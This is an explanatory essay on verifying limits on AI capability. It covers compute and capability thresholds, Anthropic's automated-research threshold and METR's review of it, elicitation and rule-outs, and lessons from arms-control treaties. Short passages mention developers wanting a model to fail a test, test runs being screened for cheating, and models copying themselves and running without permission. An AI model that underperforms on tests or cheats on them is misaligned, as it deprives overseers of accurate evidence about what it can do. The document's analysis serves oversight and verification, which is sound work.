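# Verifying limits on what AI systems can do

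## What a limit on capability is and what verifying one requires

A limit on AI capability is a rule about what an AI system is allowed to be able to do. Since 2023, developers of the largest systems have written such limits into their safety policies, mostly as levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. Researchers have also drafted treaties that would ban the development of AI that reaches a given level. The abilities include helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, and doing the research that produces better AI. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Such limits are useful to other companies and governments only if they can tell whether a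 developer is complying, and no instrument measures an AI system's abilities directly.

### Amounts and abilities

A quantitative limit sets a count or an amount, such as a number of warheads, chips or calculations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones alone. An inspector can calculate a run's total from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the running time. A thousand chips that can each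 perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would reach the 10²⁴ threshold after about 29 days. An operator may lie about any of these inputs, and checks between rival states have to allow for that, but the parties would agree on what counts as a correct answer.

A qualitative limit describes what a system can do, usually through a capability threshold, which is a written description of an ability at which a developer, a law or an agreement requires some action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI releases a model that reaches High only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains in plain words what Critical means for cyberattacks, in connection with GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level.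 The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains thresholds for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its Claude models.

| Threshold | Wording | Words that need interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (cyber) | Finds unknown security flaws and develops ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step" | "many", "well-protected", "guiding" |
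| Automated research | Can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" of researchers | "fully automate", "dramatically", "top-tier" |
| CB-1 (known weapons) | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "significantly", "basic" |
| CB-2 (novel weapons) | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back the development of novel weapons | "functionally substitute", "scarce" |

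Anthropic has tried to narrow such words for CB-2. In footnotes to the policy, it explains that the scarce experts number perhaps in the hundreds, and that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. It also explains that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and that the harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. CB-1 has no such notes. The word "significantly" in CB-1 implies a measurement of uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with the other means available to them, but the text does not give an amount.

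A drafter has to set a capability threshold at the right height as well as define it precisely. In 2025 the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High level for cyber vague and said the Critical level sounded extremely high. Astra reached the Critical level in 2026. People can dispute whether a model has crossed a vague threshold, and a very high threshold may take effect only after the harm has begun. The wording is also likely to change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

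Someone has to test a model to learn whether it has crossed such a line. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, usually a set of tasks with a scoring rule. An audit is an outside examination of a developer's claims, which may draw on documents, records and staff interviews as well as tests. Verification is the process by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping to an agreed limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it a little more loosely, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and lists audits as one method alongside tamper-resistant software records, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection. Even an excellent evaluation doesn't verify anything if the developer ran it alone and the other party has no reason to believe the report.

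Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. Anthropic's policy separates the two in dealing with sabotage by AI systems. A developer may argue that its models cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed, or that they show no tendency to deceive or sabotage users, and the two arguments need different evidence. All four thresholds in the table concern capability. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen shows a propensity, but it may still have the ability if someone steals it and trains the refusals away, so a low score caused by refusals is weak evidence of what the model could do.

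### From the wording to a finding

To conclude that a model falls below a written threshold, someone has to settle the threshold's wording, specify the danger it is meant to cover (the threat model), choose something observable that changes with the capability, test for it, and apply a decision rule to the result. Anthropic took its threshold for automated research through all of these steps in 2026, largely in public, and ran into problems at each one.

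The wording changed twice after a general rewrite in February. The February version described AI that could compress two years of earlier progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained in a change log on its website that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the amount researchers get done, and that it intended the former. In July, it settled another ambiguity by deciding that a large speedup in research from AI tools would not count if other sources of progress ran out and the overall pace stayed the same.

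Under the current text, a developer can cross the threshold in two ways. Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than about five times the cost. Or the developer could "observe or expect" its rate of progress to double, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has sustained without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. A year at double the rate would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth. The developer acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

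Those revisions reflect Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic wants to catch the start of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, because every other danger would then arrive faster. Excluding cases where the overall pace of progress stays flat makes sense for that purpose, but not for others. A developer could hand nearly all its research to AI systems and still stay under the threshold if progress from other sources slowed and the systems were not yet a full and affordable substitute for its staff. If states adopted this limit because they feared losing human oversight of research, it could therefore fail to detect that loss. The second route also concerns the pace of a whole company, so testing a single model cannot show whether the threshold has been crossed.

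An observable indicator has to stand in for "rate of progress". Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result: since October 2025 the scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold is 2, well inside that interval. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Productivity is excluded as the measure in Anthropic's text, but a treaty that referred only to "dramatic acceleration" would let its parties choose between a figure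 near 2 and one near 12.

Testing for the other route, full substitution, is no easier. Evaluators can't practically replace a whole research staff with a model for a year, so they have to test it on shorter tasks and extrapolate. Anthropic's policy does not name the tests in advance. The reasons the company gave in 2024 are that fixed tests may miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. This is sensible for a developer, but under an agreement it would let the party under inspection pick the test after seeing the model, and other parties would have good reason to object.

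Verifying a limit also requires a decision rule, which sets how much evidence is enough and who bears the burden of proof. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's broader report, which also covers later months, and thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

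On 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had reported in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both can be true, since the system card concerns one model and the statement to the regulator concerns where the company's research is heading. The phrase "observe or expect" allows for this. There is a case for counting expectations, because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it is over, but outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen.

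OpenAI applied a more cautious rule to Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. Partly for that reason, it changed some of its safety practices within two weeks. If Anthropic had used the same rule, METR's "plausible" would have been enough for it to reach a different finding from the same evidence and treat the July models as above the threshold.

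### Why failures prove less than successes

A model can do something if at least one way of using it works. These ways, or set-ups, differ in the prompt, the number of attempts, any further training, and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated tries. If S(e) is the model's success rate in set-up e, its capability is the largest value of S(e) over all the set-ups within a user's reach. An evaluator tries only some of these set-ups, so the best test result is a lower bound on the capability, leaving aside luck and faulty scoring.

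One genuine success, as opposed to an answer recalled from training data, proves that a model has the ability. Failures prove that the ability is absent only if the evaluator searched for it well enough. This search is called elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Statisticians can turn a run of failures into an upper bound on the success rate, but the bound covers only set-ups like the ones the evaluator tried.

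Evaluators can easily miss what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, namely best-of-N, in which the evaluator takes the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. That may well have been right at the time, because a rule-out, the reasoned finding that a model does not reach a threshold, depends heavily on how far the model is from that threshold. If a model fails at far easier tasks, a better prompt is unlikely to make it succeed at the hard one. The same month, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that its models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin, on the grounds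 that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how wide a margin should be.

This kind of argument weakens as the distance shrinks. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that confident rule-outs were becoming "increasingly difficult" and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can come quickly. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to the firm conclusion that Astra met the Critical level. Failed attempts over the same period would probably not have supported an equally firm conclusion that it fell short. Under an agreement, an inspector could therefore prove a violation with a single demonstration, while a party that complied could only present a case that the others might not accept.

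### Computation as a stand-in

Parties can limit or test a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the capability that matters. The usual proxy is training computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the technical reasons: advanced AI needs a great deal of it, large clusters of chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, a state can withhold chips in a way that it cannot withhold an algorithm, and the amount is measurable. Chip production is also concentrated, with one manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. By contrast, methods for examining the inside of a model are not yet good enough to verify its workings to another party.

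Proposals disagree widely about where to set the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, records thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight further schemes, and in the four that name figures, outright bans start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. The highest of these figures is a million times the lowest. Some of the spread comes from differences in purpose, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge a deeper cause. Nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, so they chose a low threshold.

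A fixed limit on training computation allows more capable systems over time, because better algorithms and data let a developer get more ability from the same computation. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, as in Anthropic's worked example, a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would be equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ at today's efficiency after one year and 9 × 10²⁴ after two. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴, exceeds their limit, but a permitted run would match that scale in about fifteen months. The rate of change may also vary. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed most of it to AI. If METR is right, a limit based on the older relation between computation and ability has been going out of date faster since late 2025.

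Computation at the time of use adds to the drift. An operator can let a model reason at length about a hard problem, or try many times and keep the best result, and none of this counts towards a cap on training. Some drafters have responded by limiting other quantities too. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two proposals that also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, and the MIRI draft forbids anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. To address better algorithms, the MIRI draft lets the parties change the thresholds and requires them to restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. The research restriction is itself a qualitative limit, because someone has to decide which research it covers.

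OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a proxy that tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, and lower is better. OpenAI calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has reservations because values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity also lacks the physical trace that made computation attractive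 to inspectors.

A threshold on training computation can still serve as a warning, even though the abilities a model can reach with a given amount of computation change as methods improve. The threshold only has to pick out the training runs that deserve a closer look, and it can do so before training starts, when there is no model to test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one such arrangement, in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and the firms that supply the computing power confirm the notice before they grant access. The middle band of the MIRI draft, from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, works in much the same way. The parties have to lower the threshold as methods improve. Otherwise, dangerous abilities will begin to appear in runs below it, and the count of operations will not reveal the change. Even with an up-to-date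 threshold, inspectors learn only how much computation went into a model. They have to test the model itself to find out whether it can automate research or help a novice make a weapon.

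## The record of treaties that limited the quality of weapons

Arms-control negotiators have tried several times to limit what a weapon could do as well as how many a state could own. They usually couldn't observe the ability directly, so they tied the limit to something rival governments could see, such as a ship's guns or a missile test. Some of these rules worked well for decades. Under others, the parties argued over a few per cent of a missile's payload, and one treaty with nothing visible to check failed to stop a very large secret programme.

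### Battleships and declared tonnage

Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty in London in March 1936. Its text, which the naval-history site NavWeaps reproduces as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limits individual ships. No capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 14 inches in calibre. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if other naval powers had not accepted 14 by April 1937. *New London Treaty*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive from the week of the signing, calls these "qualitative limits". The treaty still expressed them as quantities, using tonnage and calibre as proxies for fighting power, because a heavier ship can carry thicker armour and a bigger gun fires a heavier shell.

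The treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the ship fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Until 1943 it also barred most new warships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, aircraft carriers excepted, so that parties could not build gradually larger cruisers until they reached battleship size. At least four months before laying a keel, each party had to tell the others the ship's displacement, length, beam, draught, horsepower, speed and guns, but nobody had the right to inspect the ship to check these details.

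Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the earlier naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspections because intelligence services could recognise a warship in a shipyard by its heavy guns and armour. Judging its weight was much harder. Germany and Italy did not sign the 1936 treaty, but both had accepted a 35,000-ton limit in other agreements and declared new battleships at that figure. The German *Bismarck* and the Italian *Littorio* each weighed about 41,000 tons, some 17 per cent over the limit. A ship's weight is roughly proportional to its length times its beam times its draught. An observer can estimate length and beam from a photograph, but a government can hide the entire excess by understating the draught by 15 per cent.

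Japan stayed outside the treaty, the gun limit rose to 16 inches, and in 1938 the parties raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 tons. War ended the arrangement the next year. Precise definitions had helped the parties agree on what counted as a violation, but they had only the owner's declaration to check against the limit, so they had little chance of detecting an excess of 6,000 tons.

### Missiles and the flight test

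The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Both countries also had missiles and radars for shooting down aircraft, and either might try to upgrade them into a missile defence. To prevent this, each party undertook in Article VI not to give its other systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and "not to test them in an ABM mode" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy). The first promise limited ability, which outsiders could not check directly. The second concerned an event at a test range, and the treaty's definition of an interceptor relies on the same event, covering any missile "of a type tested in an ABM mode" (Federation of American Scientists copy).

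The Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The parties therefore relied on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors.

These sensors could detect a test, but the treaty did not define a test "in an ABM mode". Before signing, the United States had offered examples, such as firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile. In 1973 and 1974 American observers saw what looked like a Soviet air-defence radar tracking missiles in flight. The activity stopped after the United States complained, and the two governments agreed on a fuller definition in 1978. The problem returned in the 1990s, when the United States was developing defences against shorter-range missiles, because the treaty gave no speed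 or range at which a target became "strategic". In 1997 negotiators agreed to limit test targets to a speed of 5 kilometres a second and a range of 3,500 kilometres, but that agreement never took effect.

Another dispute concerned technologies that nobody had in 1972. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, an agreed statement required the parties to discuss specific limits if someone created missile defences based on "other physical principles". When the Reagan administration began research on space-based defences, its supporters read this as permission to develop and test them. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the text was at best ambiguous and that projects using post-1972 technology were fully consistent with it. On the restrictive reading, the treaty banned the development and testing of all airborne and space-based systems. The same test flight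 could therefore be legal or illegal depending on how one read a clause that both governments had signed. The limits on early-warning radars were easier to apply because Article VI regulated where a party could build them, and American satellites eventually found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one.

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, relied more heavily on flight tests. It aimed to limit long-range nuclear arms "quantitatively and qualitatively" (Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty, 1979). By then one missile could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads under a nose cone, so the negotiators agreed on a counting rule. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile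 of that type counted as carrying them, even if the owner had also tested it with one. Every launcher of a type developed and tested for such missiles counted as a launcher of them. The treaty went further at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where it counted every launcher.

The rule overcounts, but the parties accepted it because it gave them a limit they could check from space. START I, the 1991 treaty that followed, also guarded against a party testing a missile with fewer warheads than it could carry. In the copy that the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor publishes, a new type of missile normally counts as carrying the largest number of warheads tested on it. For some types, including those with one warhead, the count also cannot be lower than 40 per cent of the missile's payload divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down. A new missile that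 could lift 2,000 kilograms, and had flown with a single 300-kilogram warhead, would count as carrying at least two.

SALT II also limited new designs. Its text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, barred both sides from flight-testing or deploying types of intercontinental missile "not flight-tested as of May 1, 1979", with an exception for one light missile each. A missile counted as new if it differed from older ones in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or payload. The Soviet Union presented its SS-25 as a modernised version of an old missile, the SS-13, but the United States called it a second new type, partly because of its payload. The Senate never ratified SALT II. Ronald Reagan cited the SS-25 when he abandoned the agreement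 in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Each side could agree more easily on whether an event had happened at a test range than on a 5 per cent difference in a quantity that both had to estimate from afar. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is hard to agree on for the same reason, because it depends on an uncertain estimate of how much progress has sped up.

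For bombers, the SALT II negotiators had to come closer to defining a weapon by what it could do. The treaty covered any future aircraft that could do a heavy bomber's job "in a manner similar or superior" to existing ones, and left a joint commission to agree on the criteria. An aircraft of a bomber type could be left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not do the job. The Soviet Union promised to add such features to 31 tanker aircraft within six months.

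### Biological weapons and purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording usefully covers agents nobody has invented yet. But a state may legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and it could use the same bacteria and fermenter in a weapons programme. An inspector would therefore have to judge the state's intentions, and the convention does not provide for inspectors.

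The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that violated it. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the older Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which other states could see.

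The convention's record suggests that AI limits that depend on purpose would be hard to verify. A company could truthfully describe a model with expert knowledge of viruses as a tool for vaccine research, even if the model were equally able to help design a weapon. Capability thresholds avoid the question of intent, but verifying them still requires something an outsider can observe.

### Why the flight test worked, and whether AI has one

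The best of these rules restricted events that outsiders could observe, usually tests, instead of abilities that nobody could see. This works only if the owner must test a weapon before relying on it and outsiders have a good chance of detecting the test. Suppose a new missile needs k flight tests and a rival detects each one with probability d. If the detections are independent, the whole series goes undetected with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. With ten tests and a 50% chance of detecting each, that is about one in a thousand.

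The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to Baker, a party that wanted to maintain or improve such missiles would have had to fly them at those ranges, so monitoring the flights might have been enough to detect cheating. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate. A worldwide network of 300 sensor stations has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. However, some weapons can be used without a full test, as when the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima because its designers were confident that the design would work.

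AI developers don't test their systems at visible sites like missile ranges. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that treaty monitoring relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. A developer can test a model's skill at cyberattacks on its own servers, where the work looks from outside like any other use of the same chips. In the formula, d is close to zero, so the developer can run thousands of tests and a rival will probably notice none of them. The developer also doesn't need tests in the way a missile designer does. A missile carries multiple warheads only if someone designs it to, but a model can pick up an ability during general training that nobody intended or thought to look for.

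The release of a model is visible, but a rule tied to release would address some dangers better than others. It could help keep amateurs from using a model to make weapons, because most of them can get access only after release. It would come too late for automated research, which a developer can carry out with a model it never releases. The start of a large training run is the closest thing AI has to a rocket launch, but observers can learn from it only the scale of the run and little about what the model will be able to do.

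An agreement could also create the observable event that AI development lacks. Baker describes arms treaties that made parties display missiles to inspectors, or open roofs so that satellites could look in. An AI agreement could similarly require developers to run an agreed test in front of inspectors at set points in training and again before release. Under a counting rule like SALT II's, if any version of a model passed the test with any harness, every model built from the same base would count as having the ability. This rule would suit AI quite well, because passing a test proves more about a model's abilities than failing one. Inspectors could also borrow from START I and presume that a model trained above a certain scale has the ability until its developer shows otherwise.

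Both rules would cover some harmless models, and nobody has tried either between rival states. A developer also has a reason to want its model to fail a test that could subject it to a capability limit. The missile treaties had less of this problem, because a missile that fails is useless and generals therefore want their tests to succeed.

### Civilian uses and the price of inspection

When an ability can't be seen from a distance, inspectors can look from closer up if the other side lets them. Vaynman and Volpe offer a general account of when states agree to such inspections, based on two features of weapons technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely a technology spreads through the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much an inspector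 might learn about things outside the agreement. They coded 24 technologies as 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953: almost no agreements |

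The bottom right-hand cell is called the "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but can't accept them because the inspectors would see too much. The five cases in this cell produced only one arms-control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification.

Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence that the technology itself matters comes from rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on their first limits. Other scholars credit better reconnaissance satellites.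 Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence, in a 1971 estimate, attributed the change to visible differences between the rockets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and by their criteria military and civilian AI are indeed hard to distinguish. A model is a file whose size and shape don't reveal its purpose. Developers use the same chips and much the same training for a coding assistant and for a system that attacks networks, and they can run both in the same building. Further training or a new harness can convert one into the other in far less time than a shipyard needs to turn a freighter into a warship. Integration is also high, so an inspector with free access to a leading model might learn the methods behind a company's whole product range, or find weaknesses in military systems that use the model. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states would do better to regulate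 behaviour, such as particular uses of AI, than to limit capabilities. They concede that this means responding only after the damage is done, which would be inadequate for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

Their conclusion about AI is less secure than their findings about weapons. They excluded technologies that merely enable or enhance weapons from the data, reasoning that states have little to gain from limiting them, and then describe AI as an enabling technology. They are also concerned with telling military from civilian uses. A capability limit that applies to every model, whoever owns it, removes that problem, though inspectors still have to determine whether a model exceeds the limit. Integration may also differ between stages of development. Millions of people and firms use AI models, but only a few companies train the most capable ones, at a limited number of sites.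 If inspectors concentrated on those sites, AI would look more like nuclear technology, where military and civilian equipment is equally hard to tell apart but states have accepted intrusive inspections for half a century. However, training sites hold some of a company's most valuable secrets, so the comparison helps only if inspectors can work without learning them.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

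Nuclear inspectors also rely on a proxy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to make nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this mainly by accounting for uranium and plutonium. Baker says this is because these materials are the hardest part of a bomb to obtain and their radioactivity makes them unusually easy to track. The agency sets the amount of each material it considers enough for a weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Critics say that a state could build a bomb with an eighth to a half of these amounts. Even in the world's best-developed inspection system, it is clear what inspectors are counting, but experts dispute how those amounts relate to a state's ability to build a bomb.

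The agency can report a problem to the UN Security Council when it can't verify a state's compliance, even if it hasn't shown that the state diverted material. Baker sums up this principle as "guilty until verified innocent", but adds that in practice the agency tends to hold back such reports until it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. If the principle were applied to AI, an inconclusive test result would count against the developer. OpenAI treated its own "cannot rule out" finding for Astra in much the same way.

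The worst failures happened at sites that inspectors did not visit. The original agreements covered only facilities that a state had declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones while under inspection, and part of Iraq's programme ran in buildings next to declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed that programme, the agency negotiated an Additional Protocol, which allows inspectors to visit almost any location in a state that has accepted it. Baker finds no known major failure under the stronger system, but notes that hardly any state has tested it. The equivalent gap in AI would be a developer that submits one model for testing and keeps a more capable one to itself, which even a perfect test of the first model would not reveal.

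Baker, who did much of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, is optimistic, but only if governments have ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the secrets on them and begin with a modest, incomplete system that they can strengthen later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, sometimes after an embarrassing failure. But this optimism applies to rules on large training runs, which leave traces in hardware. Baker also gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level "as measured by some objective benchmark". Chip inspections could help show that a declared training run took place as described, but the rule would still depend on the benchmark, and there is no precedent in nuclear history for building one.

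### Scoring the treaties

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to score 31 arms-control agreements on the intensity of their verification. They produced the score at a two-day research event in April 2026. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines six features of each agreement. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2. Whether inspections happen automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means have lower weights.

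START I scores highest, at 58.69, followed by its successor New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons average about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there are many exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, scores 36.47, almost twice as much as the ban on biological weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. They say the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other, while agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks.

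The data can't separate that explanation from Vaynman and Volpe's. The top three treaties are all between Washington and Moscow, and all concern missiles and bombers, which are easy to recognise, so either the politics or the weapons could account for the high scores. The 31 agreements range from the seabed to outer space, so most kinds of weapon have only a handful of cases, and biological weapons have very few. The weights are also a matter of choice, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. They provide a tool that lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

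The score also measures what a treaty provides for, not how well it works. Because of how it is defined, an agreement that relies on satellites alone will score low, even though satellites were enough to count missile silos. For AI, Wan and colleagues think reporting duties and checks that start when a developer reaches a set trigger are more feasible than deep access to systems or training data. Those lighter measures resemble the declarations of 1936. They would give other governments a developer's own account of its models, which someone would still have to verify.

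## What capability tests can and cannot show

The most direct way to check a declaration about a model is to give the model a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. Developers, non-profits and government institutes run such tests for cyberattacks, biology and AI research, and developers cite the results when they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A test score depends on the tasks, the harness, the budget and the scoring as well as the model, and several tests from 2026 could have led to the opposite finding if the evaluators had made other choices.

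### From a set of tasks to a verdict

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a complete procedure for testing capabilities. METR starts with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure their difficulty, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, generally with the same instructions as the model, and averages the times of those who succeed.

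METR then connects the model to a harness and starts on elicitation. It tries the model on a small development set, picks a suitable harness and fixes failures caused by the set-up, such as a model writing commands in a format the harness can't read. The score comes from a separate, larger test set, because evaluators who adjusted the harness on the scored tasks could end up fitting it to them.

The model attempts each task in the test set six times, with limits on time and on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This makes about a thousand runs. Software and human reviewers then search the records for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens, and the human reviewers correct the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

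The last step, comparing the result with a threshold, requires judgement. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR had already judged that models slightly better than GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or by copying themselves and running without permission. The new score was in line with the existing trend, so METR extended that judgement to the new model. This is reasonable, but another evaluator could accept the estimate and still dispute the conclusion, because no threshold defines how many hours would be too many.

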